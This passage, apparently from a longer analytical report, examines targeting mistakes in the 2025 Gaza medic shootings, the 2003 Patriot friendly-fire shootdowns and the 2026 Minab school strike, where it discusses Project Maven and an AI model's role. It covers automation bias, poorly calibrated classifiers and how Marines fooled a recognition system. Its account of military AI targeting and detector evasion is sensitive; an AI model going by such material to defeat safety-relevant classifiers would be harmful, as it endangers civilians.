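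Questioning Abed made the soldiers more certain. The military says he was identified as a Hamas operative in a first interrogation and cleared by later checks. *Israeli troops shot at Gaza aid workers from 'point-blank range'* (van der Merwe, 2025), a Sky News report, summarises inquiry documents obtained by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. They reportedly show that the soldier who questioned him spoke no Arabic, but the military told Sky News that an Arabic speaker from the team had done it. Abed denies any link to Hamas and says the soldiers stripped and beat him. Even if the questioner spoke Arabic, the answers of a captive whose colleagues the soldiers had just shot were poor evidence that he belonged to Hamas.

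The mistake persisted. Although the military had released Abed on the day of the shooting, an official on 5 April still described the first vehicle as a Hamas vehicle and its dead as Hamas members, according to JNS's *Not the first time Hamas has abused ambulances*.

### Why the convoy looked like reinforcements

Other vehicles, including an ambulance and a fire engine, passed the ambush unharmed during the next hour. At 4:47 the soldiers detained a father and son on foot and did not shoot. The military cites this restraint as evidence that its troops were not firing indiscriminately, and it is good evidence for that hour.

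A medic named Refaat Radwan was filming on his phone as he and a colleague searched for the missing crew. At 5:01 they drove past the damaged ambulance without noticing it, and nobody fired. Eight minutes later the soldiers shot at Radwan's ambulance. By then it had joined the convoy and parked near the damaged one, and its crew had got out.

Reinforcements might stop beside a stricken vehicle and jump out, but rescuers do so almost every time. The sight was therefore weak evidence of an attack, and it seemed stronger because of what the soldiers already believed about the first vehicle. The effect can be written as

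P(convoy hostile) = P(first hostile) × P(convoy hostile | first hostile) + P(first harmless) × P(convoy hostile | first harmless)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a convoy stopping beside a Hamas car is hostile 50% of the time, since medics also come for wounded policemen, and that a convoy stopping beside an ambulance is hostile 2% of the time. A commander who is 95% sure that the first vehicle belonged to Hamas should put the chance that the convoy is hostile at about 48%. A commander who is only 20% sure should put it at about 12%. The first estimate is four times as high, though both commanders know the same things about the convoy itself.

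The soldiers in the ambush seem not to have considered that more ambulances might come for the first one, and The Jerusalem Post notes that the military did not explain why. According to Earshot and Forensic Architecture's summary of Haaretz's reporting, the inquiry found that the unit had been told to expect more ambulances in the area, and that army rules designated the road as safe for rescue workers and civilians. The military left both findings out of its public summary.

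The military counters that Hamas repeatedly uses ambulances to move fighters and weapons, which medical staff in Gaza largely deny. Even if the military is right, using an ambulance for transport is different from driving a marked convoy up to Israeli soldiers to attack them. According to the leaked documents, the army had not encountered that kind of attack during the war.

### Two partial views and one judgement

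At 5:06 drone operators warned the soldiers that suspicious vehicles were approaching. The operators could see five moving vehicles, and surveillance later showed the vehicles stopping and people getting out quickly. The operators could not tell that the vehicles were ambulances. The military described the approach as rapid, but Sky News estimated from Radwan's video that the vehicles were travelling at around 25 miles per hour, and the leaked documents reportedly describe the approach as slow. Even a fast approach would have been weak evidence of a threat, because ambulances often drive fast.

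The vehicles stopped about 20 metres from some of the troops, but the inquiry found that the unit's deputy commander, who commanded the ambush, could see only the fire engine from his position. He took it for an ordinary truck and could not fully see its lights.

Neither the operators nor the commander had seen a weapon. The operators did not know what kind of vehicles these were, and the commander saw only one of the five. Together, they had evidence only that several unidentified vehicles had stopped nearby and that people were running from them. Because the commander believed the first vehicle had belonged to Hamas, he decided that Hamas had discovered the ambush and was about to attack.

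The drone operators reported a sudden stop, and the commander saw people running. These were two sightings of the same event, but they may have seemed to confirm each other. It is not publicly known whether the operators told the commander they could not identify the vehicles or only that the convoy was suspicious. The inquiry collected radio recordings, which might show what they said.

The commander fired first, and the other 23 soldiers followed, according to The Jerusalem Post. If his position hid the ambulances from him, a soldier elsewhere in the ambush may have had a better view. But once he fired, the others had a strong reason to assume he had identified an enemy, so their shots were not independent judgements that the convoy was hostile.

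### The claim that the vehicles had no lights

The military first said, on 29 March, that troops had fired on "Hamas vehicles" and then on others that "advanced suspiciously", as Euronews (2025) reports. On 31 March a spokesman added that the vehicles had approached "without headlights or emergency signals". Neither statement mentioned a mistake by the commander.

By then rescuers had recovered the bodies and Radwan's phone from a mass grave at the site. His video, which became public on 4 April, shows marked vehicles with flashing emergency lights, crews in reflective clothing, and shooting that starts without warning. According to the BBC's *'Operational misunderstanding' led to killing of Gaza medics, IDF inquiry says*, the military withdrew its statement as "mistaken" and blamed inaccurate testimony from the soldiers.

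The claim about the lights is also odd because the soldiers had taken the first ambulance for a Hamas police car on account of its flashing lights. The supposed lack of lights was then used to explain why the convoy looked hostile. Vehicles could thus seem hostile with or without flashing lights, much as the vehicles in Uruzgan could seem hostile whichever route they took.

Since the video appeared, the dispute has been about whether the commander could see the lights. The public summary cites "poor night visibility". The commander had told investigators that his night-vision goggles prevented him from seeing the lights on the fire engine, an explanation they called "arguable". Military experts interviewed by the Washington Post thought that goggles would have amplified the lights, which should also have been visible to the naked eye (Loveluck, Shih and Berger, in *IDF says 'misunderstanding'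 led to killings of Gaza emergency workers*). Abed, whom the soldiers were holding on the ground among them, told Sky News that he saw the red lights flickering.

Earshot and Forensic Architecture used the echoes of the gunshots to place the soldiers on a raised sandbank 38 to 48 metres from the vehicles, with an unobstructed view of them. This is strong evidence about the group, but the echoes cannot show which soldier was the commander. Haaretz provided more direct evidence about him, reporting that investigators took him back to the scene, found that the lights would have been clearly visible from the soldiers' position, and did not accept his account. If that is accurate, the military published an explanation that its own investigators doubted. The military did not respond to Sky News' questions about the documents.

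Poor visibility also explains less of the shooting as the soldiers came closer. The inquiry found that the shooting lasted about three minutes, but Radwan's phone recorded at least 844 shots in five and a half minutes. Earshot and Forensic Architecture conclude that the soldiers walked forward while firing and then shot from between the vehicles, once from within four metres of the medic Ashraf Abu Libda. Har-Even's team found no evidence of executions, and he said that the soldiers realised only at point-blank range that the people were unarmed. The doctor who did the autopsies told Sky News that decomposition prevented his team from determining the range of the shots. The recordings are better evidence of the range, and they make it hard to attribute the last shots to what the commander could see from his first position.

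### The UN vehicle

Har-Even's inquiry found that in the third shooting, the soldiers recognised the pickup as a UN vehicle and fired anyway. They said they wanted to make it leave, but they fired directly at it and killed Shahtout. Har-Even called this "against the rules of engagement, 100 percent". He also said that the unit already knew it had killed unarmed paramedics, so its earlier belief about Hamas reinforcements cannot excuse the shooting.

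A marking protects people only if someone sees it, believes it and acts on it. In the World Central Kitchen strike, the drone's camera did not show the logos, and a brigade that suspected a hijacking might not have believed them anyway. At 5:18, by the military's account, the soldiers saw the UN markings and believed them, but did not hold their fire. A brighter sign, a better camera or a program that recognised emblems would have given them no new information, and the rule against firing already existed. An order to stop the ambush as soon as the soldiers found the dead medics might have helped.

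The time of this shooting is in dispute. A UN official told Sky News that the organisation lost contact with its employee at around six, and the surviving paramedic Asaad al-Nasasra remembers the pickup arriving after sunrise, which was at 5:42. If they are right, the soldiers fired in daylight, most of an hour after they had attacked the convoy, which would make it harder to blame darkness or the confusion of a fight. Earshot and Forensic Architecture also describe gunfire that stopped a UN minibus at about 6:05 and say the driver escaped. The military's published list of three shootings does not include the one at the minibus.

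### Six alleged Hamas members

The military first said that nine of the dead were militants and later reduced the number to six, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli probe into killing of 15 Palestinian medics finds 'professional failures'* (2025). The military has published no evidence for either figure. The only alleged operative it named, Mohammad Amin Ibrahim Shubaki, is not among the fifteen victims whom the UN and the rescue services identified. *Two hours of terror* (van der Merwe, Simon and Al Khaldi, 2025) reports that Airwars searched the victims' social media and found no links to armed groups, though Airwars cautioned that such a search gives only a partial picture.

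Even proof that the six belonged to Hamas would not justify the original judgement, because the soldiers did not know who was in the vehicles. The military acknowledged that all the emergency workers were unarmed and wearing paramedic vests. The Jerusalem Post reports that the military did not use the six as an excuse for the mistakes.

After the inquiry, the Israeli military dismissed the deputy commander, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report, and reprimanded the brigade commander. The inquiry criticised the decision to crush the rescue vehicles but found no attempt to hide the killings. The Red Crescent rejected the findings as "full of lies". Its spokeswoman, Nebal Farsakh, said the findings justified the killings and reduced them to one field commander's personal error.

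### The criminal investigation

Har-Even had opposed criminal charges, according to The Jerusalem Post. On 19 August 2026, military prosecutors nevertheless decided that the shooting raised a reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct and ordered the military police to investigate. The investigations into this shooting and the killing of five-year-old Hind Rajab and her family were the first criminal investigations the military had announced into its troops' conduct in the Gaza war, according to *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026).

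The IDF did not specify which of the three shootings had raised the suspicion, and said it could give no further details because of the investigation. Its statement says that in the last shooting troops fired at "an additional vehicle" and that it "later became apparent" that this belonged to the UN. Read literally, this means the soldiers did not recognise the vehicle when they fired, whereas the 2025 inquiry indicated that they did. The difference matters for any prosecution, because a soldier who knew the vehicle was the UN's cannot argue that he mistook it for an enemy vehicle.

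## Patriot missile batteries, 2003: friendly aircraft classified as missiles

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. They hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, and a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April. Both times, a computer first wrongly classified the aircraft as a hostile missile, and soldiers acted on its report. In the strikes described earlier, either people made the wrong inference or nobody outside the military knows what part software played. Of the two Patriot cases, the Tornado is clearer because the published findings identify the software's faulty assumption.

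### How the computer classified a track

A Patriot battery tracks objects in the air by radar, and a computer classifies each one. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns.

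A contractor's engineer once told him that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, in crowded air, where classification mistakes are far more likely. This was distribution shift, although engineers had written the rules by hand instead of training a model on examples, as developers do for image detectors such as those in Project Maven.

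The batteries' task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. How a track was classified therefore affected whether a crew was allowed to fire.

The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. In the system called identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station or another aircraft sends this signal, and a transponder on the military aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted form called Mode 4 and a simpler, unencrypted one called Mode 1.

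Both signs were only indirect evidence of a missile. A missile never answers an IFF signal, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, so silence is strong evidence of a missile only if friendly aircraft nearly always answer. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq and that the weakness had already appeared in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had shown enough resolve to fix it.

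### A Tornado with a silent transponder

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. Its crew were Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that ground crew tested Mode 4 of the aircraft's IFF transponder before the engines started and found it working. The navigator also checked the switches at the right times, but there is no firm evidence that the transponder answered any signal during the flight. The inquiry considered a power failure the most likely cause, and the cockpit warning did not show every failure of that kind. The crew could not follow the procedure for flying home without IFF because they did not know that theirs had failed.

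At 2:48 a.m. local time, the pilot had just begun his descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The descent fitted the computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF signal and got no answer. The crew followed their rules of engagement and fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, perhaps because he counts from a later moment. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire while its flight path changed. They could have used part of a minute to watch the track, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the label. People are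 also much less willing to wait when they think a missile is heading for their radar.

The crew had almost no other information with which to check the missile classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the inquiry thought the poor connection with headquarters may have been part of the reason. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, concludes that the battery depended on one source of identification, Mode 4, which failed.

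One late shipment may thus have removed two safeguards, the Mode 1 codes and the air picture. Losing the air picture probably mattered more. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, it would not have replied in Mode 1 even with the codes loaded, but headquarters might have known that two Tornados were on their way home.

### Criteria for missiles that Iraq did not fire

The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF inquiry said they should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war. Any alarm about such a missile was therefore false, although the Patriot crew could not have known this on the third day of the air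 campaign.

The criteria were broad because, as McCarthy points out, the Army stations Patriots all over the world, and they have to recognise many kinds of missile. Broad criteria also reduce the risk of missing a real missile, and a missed anti-radiation missile could kill the crew. But covering weapons the local enemy does not have gives the crew no extra protection and increases the number of friendly aircraft that might fit the criteria by accident.

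A calculation shows how much the breadth of the criteria can matter. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, which it rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Suppose that one anti-radiation missile appears for every 4,000 friendly aircraft, which is generous for a war in which none appeared. Suppose also that such missiles always fit the profile and never answer. If *f* is the share of friendly aircraft that fail to answer and *p* is the share that fit the profile, and the two are independent, the odds that a silent, matching track is a missile are

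1 : (4,000 × *f* × *p*)

The values of *f* and *p* below are invented.

| Friendly aircraft that fit the profile | Chance of a missile if 1% fail to answer | Chance of a missile if 10% fail to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 71% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 71% |

Making the profile ten times as selective does as much good as making transponders ten times as reliable. It is therefore hard to say whether the transponder or the criteria caused the error, since improving either would have made the label more trustworthy. The Army could have changed the criteria before the war without modifying any aircraft. But if there were no real anti-radiation missiles, that change would not have been enough to make the label trustworthy.

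A wrong assumption about how Patriot batteries would be used led to the opposite error in 1991, when a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) explains that the computer's timing error grew the longer it ran, until it could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they did not hurry to install it because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

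### The Navy F/A-18

Pilots already distrusted the Patriot because its radars often locked on to friendly aircraft. After one battery locked on to a US F-16 on 25 March, the pilot took it for an enemy battery and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, was killed by a Patriot on 2 April. In his last e-mail home, he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

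*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) describes US Central Command's published summary of its investigation. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which recorded the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was coming towards it. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles fired. The summary did not explain how anybody could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile.

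Hawley explains that radar interference had produced a track where there was no missile. Ding adds that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile trajectories, known as "ghost tracks". If this is what happened, the second battery's report did not confirm that there was a missile, because the two radars had produced the false track together.

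Hawley also describes the launch differently. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's own seeker then searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

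These accounts may describe the same order, which Central Command counted as an order to fire because it had that effect. But if Hawley is right, the safeguard introduced after the first shootdown contributed to the second. The safeguard depended on an officer remembering, within seconds, that a command to get ready would also launch a missile.

### Nine missiles and two aircraft

US units fired the Patriot in 11 engagements during the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two killed friendly aircrew, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the other as a probable success. Ding gives a friendly-fire share of 25%, or three incidents in 12 engagements, but that includes the F-16, which a Patriot tracked but did not fire at.

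The same two errors occurred over 41,000 sorties, a rate of about one in 20,000. That rate measures the risk to a friendly flight, while the 18% is the share of decisions to fire that were wrong. A test that flew a few hundred friendly aircraft past a battery might easily have found no errors and still have shown little about how far to trust an alarm in a war with so few enemy missiles.

### What the inquiries blamed

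Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder. Its investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British junior defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004). In the F/A-18 case, Central Command also found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but it gave no details, as *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports.

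| Inquiry | What it blamed | What it recommended in public |
|---|---|---|
| RAF board, Tornado | Broad missile criteria, weak rules of engagement, training to fire early, an isolated battery, missing Mode 1 codes, the failed transponder, flight routes and misleading instructions to aircrew | Research into transponder failures, closer coordination of airspace, and British follow-up of US action |
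| US Central Command, Tornado | The failed transponder | Nothing reported |
| US Central Command, F/A-18 | Two batteries and a command centre that reinforced one another's mistake, and breaches of launch procedure | No disciplinary action |
| Defense Science Board, all incidents | Mode 4, poor sharing of data between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit the war | Repair of Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, a better shared air picture, and more control for operators |

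Central Command's explanation of the Tornado shootdown is incomplete. The dead transponder explains why the computer did not recognise the aircraft as friendly, but not why it classified the Tornado as a missile. The aircraft's flight also had to fit the computer's criteria for a missile.

The British list is fuller, but the published summary does not recommend that the US Army narrow the criteria. The RAF could not rewrite American software, and the British board did ask that the Americans receive its full report. The Defense Science Board's public summary recommends changes to software, displays and training but does not mention the criteria. The classified reports may address the criteria.

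### Trusting the label

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory for a separate study because Major General Michael Vane, who commanded its air defence centre, worried about "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. Hawley concluded that the Army had encouraged automation bias. After the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". The RAF inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to recognise generic threats but had not practised identifying false alarms.

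The Army had less excuse for this trust than its crews did. Hawley found that operational tests before the war had shown the computer misclassifying tracks. Developers had not fully corrected the fault, and training courses did not warn about it. No one had ever tested the assumption that operators would catch the errors. In 1992 Hawley had written a paper on the dangers of automating air defence. A senior warrant officer who worked on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003.

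The term "automation bias" fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado only loosely, since it suggests that they neglected other evidence. They had a missile symbol on their screen, an unanswered identification signal and orders that allowed them to fire. The officer in the F/A-18 case may have had more evidence. Hawley says that the Army's board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight when he could have. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the board knew by then that the target was an American jet.

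The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data from the ship's Aegis combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to the official inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. They believed that an Iranian fighter was descending to attack, while the data showed a slower aircraft climbing in a civilian air corridor. The popular account, in which the crew trusted a fighter label over contrary data, therefore puts too much blame on the computer. The label seems to have started with people, who reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says that the recorded data show a different code. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's errors, and Fogarty corrected its speed, altitude and route, according to the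 Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Navy attributed the misreading to "scenario fulfillment", a form of confirmation bias. Ding reports that later studies gave more weight to overload and awkward displays. The screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes in their heads. The system may also have moved the airliner's track number to a US aircraft that was landing on a carrier, in which case some of the crew were reading accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

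### What changed after 2003

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. If it had been in force earlier, this order would have prevented the Tornado shootdown, provided a controller had recognised the aircraft. But Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anybody to ask permission, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the order could not cause a false negative. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

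The head of RAF Strike Command added two recommendations that dealt with the silent transponder. He wanted each aircraft to exchange an IFF signal with a controller after take-off, and the cockpit warning to work in every kind of failure. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations, and The Times reported that all Tornados would receive a new IFF system.

The Army revised the Patriot's software and tested it in 2006. It also tried out a new control centre, because it no longer thought two people in a van should decide when to fire. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Some of these errors may have been due to the soldiers' poor training rather than the software. The Army's request to release the software mostly ignored these human problems.

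Training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach operators to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. But by 2017 courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became experts, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

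Experts disagree about the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that soldiers should make the final decision, but he warns that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in within seconds when it is wrong. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much in the time they had. He blames a development process in which soldiers try out a system only when it is nearly finished and its basic design is too expensive to change.

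The Tornado case supports Ding's view more than the board's. An operator with a veto but no air picture would have had little reason to use the veto, and the people who chose the criteria had years to ask which missiles Iraq possessed. More human control might have helped in the F/A-18 case, where an officer wanted to wait but could not because the system was in automatic mode.

US forces have continued to shoot at their own aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, an Aegis ship like the *Vincennes*, misidentified a Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and shot it down. Officials called the incident preventable despite the constant threat from Houthi missiles and drones, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). On 4 December 2026 a US aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and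 the pilot ejected safely. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the investigation continues and that the Pentagon will now call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

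## Project Maven and the Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. A wall had separated it from the base for about nine years, but the US target record still classified it as a Guard facility, and the US attacked it on the assumption that this was still correct.

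People left the record uncorrected and approved the target. The record also passed through the Maven Smart System, software that helps US forces assemble and rank targets, and officials say some staff trusted the software too much. Nobody has published evidence that Maven misclassified the school. The classification was already wrong when Maven received it, whereas in the Patriot shootdowns the computer itself misclassified what its radar was tracking.

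### From an image to a proposed target

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to drone video and other imagery, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). Google was an early contractor but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir later took over as the main integrator. The name now covers the image detectors and a much larger system built around them.

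Developers train a detector on images in which people have marked the objects of interest. Given a new image, the detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a class, such as "truck" or "missile launcher", and a confidence score. The software shows the operator only the boxes with confidence scores above a chosen threshold. A box labelled "truck" contains no information about who owns the truck or what it is for.

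The wider system supplies that kind of context. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. These inputs include stored intelligence about places, so a building in a satellite image can appear on an operator's map with a description written years earlier. The system also helps to identify and prioritise targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says that Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, provided "an additional reasoning layer" within Maven during the war. Analysts, lawyers and commanders review the proposed targets before anyone fires.

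A detector that labels a school bus as a missile launcher has made a recognition error. If the system correctly shows a building but the database lists it as a headquarters when it is a school, the error is in the record. Better cameras and training images reduce recognition errors, but they help correct the record only if somebody compares it with what the camera shows.

### How often the detectors are right

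Few accuracy figures for Maven's detectors are public, and the best known are out of date. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024) reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure dropped to about 30%. These hit rates do not measure how often the software mistakes something else for a tank, so an operator cannot use them to judge how far to trust a tank label. Image models have improved greatly since then, and the Pentagon has made Maven central to its operations, but there seems to be no newer public test of its detectors.

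Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%* (2021) describes a more instructive failure, in an experimental US Air Force program separate from Maven. The program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Staff then gave it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its own estimate of its accuracy was still 90%.

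This was distribution shift, but the sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the result can't show how much of the drop came from the angle alone. The failure was dangerous because the system was poorly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence didn't match how often it was right. Its 90% confidence implied odds of nine to one in favour, but its 25% accuracy meant odds of three to one against, so anyone who took the score at face value would have overestimated the odds by a factor of 27. An equally inaccurate program that reported 25% confidence would have given its users reason to look again.

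People can also change the conditions on purpose. Crootof describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. An enemy has an obvious reason to cause false negatives like these, but civilians cannot know which of their habits a detector might take for a threat.

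These tests are relevant to suggestions that software misread what a camera showed, such as the car-bomb pattern proposed for the Kabul strike. They are much less relevant to Minab, where a perfect detector would have correctly reported a two-storey building. Distribution shift and out-of-date records both arise because the world differs from stored information about it, but retraining a detector does not correct a database entry.

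### How part of a base became a school

*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) traces the site in satellite images back to 2013. The table combines its findings with those of the Bloomberg investigation.

| Date | Evidence about the site |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | The building stands inside the base's outer wall, which has raised guard posts and a controlled entrance |
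| October 2016 | New walls separate it and a second building from the base. It has three new gates of its own, and two guard posts have gone |
| 2017–2018 | Bright paint on the walls and grounds, play markings, places for pupils to line up and a football pitch |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst notices the changes and records them |
| 2023–2025 | Fresh paint, and people outside the entrances on school days |

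The old label had once been correct. Shiva Amelirad, who represents an Iranian teachers' union abroad, told Amnesty that the building had been the base's command headquarters before it became a school. Amnesty could not establish when the conversion happened, but the Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* dates it to more than a decade ago.

Separate street entrances, a playground and crowds at the gates on school days are hard to explain together unless the building was a school. Each sign alone could have had another explanation. Armies build internal walls, and a base where families live may have a playground. A clinic belonging to the Guard's navy also stood behind its own wall inside the compound. But the school operated openly, so a planner did not need to rely on satellite images. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School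 Strike* (2026) cites the lawyer Marko Milanovic's point that it is hard to argue the military could not have identified the school, because journalists did so from open sources alone.

The school still had ties to the Guard. Amelirad told the Associated Press that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name, set up for families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Its pupils included officers' children as well as local children, many of them from the Baluch minority. So a record linking the building to the Guard might have remained partly true after the soldiers left. Those ties would not have made the school a lawful target, because a parent's job does not make a child a combatant. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds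 to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40, and staff at the school began calling parents to collect their children. At about 10:15, state media announced the closure of all schools. A satellite image taken at 10:23 shows the school and the base undamaged, and Iranian officials say the attack happened at 10:45. Some children were still waiting because their families had to travel in from villages. Amnesty's source in the city said most of the principals and teachers who stayed to get the children out were killed.

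The UN mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", which means the missiles that hit it were not aimed at the base next door. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an article on the campaigning website YAC News, quotes this passage. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. It found that the first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Amnesty measured about 74 metres between the school and the nearest building hit in the base. The Associated Press, writing before the UN report, was less certain how many weapons had hit the school.

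In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the journalist Banafsheh Zand says the school's location showed how the Guard uses civilians as shields. Amnesty also says Iran should not have put a school beside a base. The location would explain why children died if a missile aimed at the base had missed, but it does not explain why the US aimed at the school.

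No complete public list of the dead exists, and the published totals differ.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the evening of the strike | At least 108 | A count of bodies that the doctors thought was too low |
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 | State media had first reported about 150 |
| Minab's prosecutor, early April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician |
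| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | Including at least 123 children |

A resident of Minab passed the doctors' estimate to the Associated Press. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the prosecutor's breakdown, which is later and more detailed than the figure of 168. Other writers use 157, 165 or 175. Crootof, whose figure of 175 dates from April, describes the victims as mainly schoolgirls, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils.

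All the totals depend heavily on Iranian officials, and Amnesty could not corroborate them because it had no access to the country. Zand doubted them partly because boys would have no reason to be in a girls' school, but the Associated Press reports that boys and girls attended in separate rooms. The official announcements themselves give better reason for caution. On 3 March the judiciary's news agency reported at least 110 dead schoolchildren but counted 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120.

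### The record that nobody corrected

The coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose data labelled the school as a military objective. For this, Völkerrechtsblog cites the New York Times' account of the military's preliminary findings in March. The date of the entry's last review is not public, but the walls had been built by October 2016, so the description of the building was at least nine years out of date.

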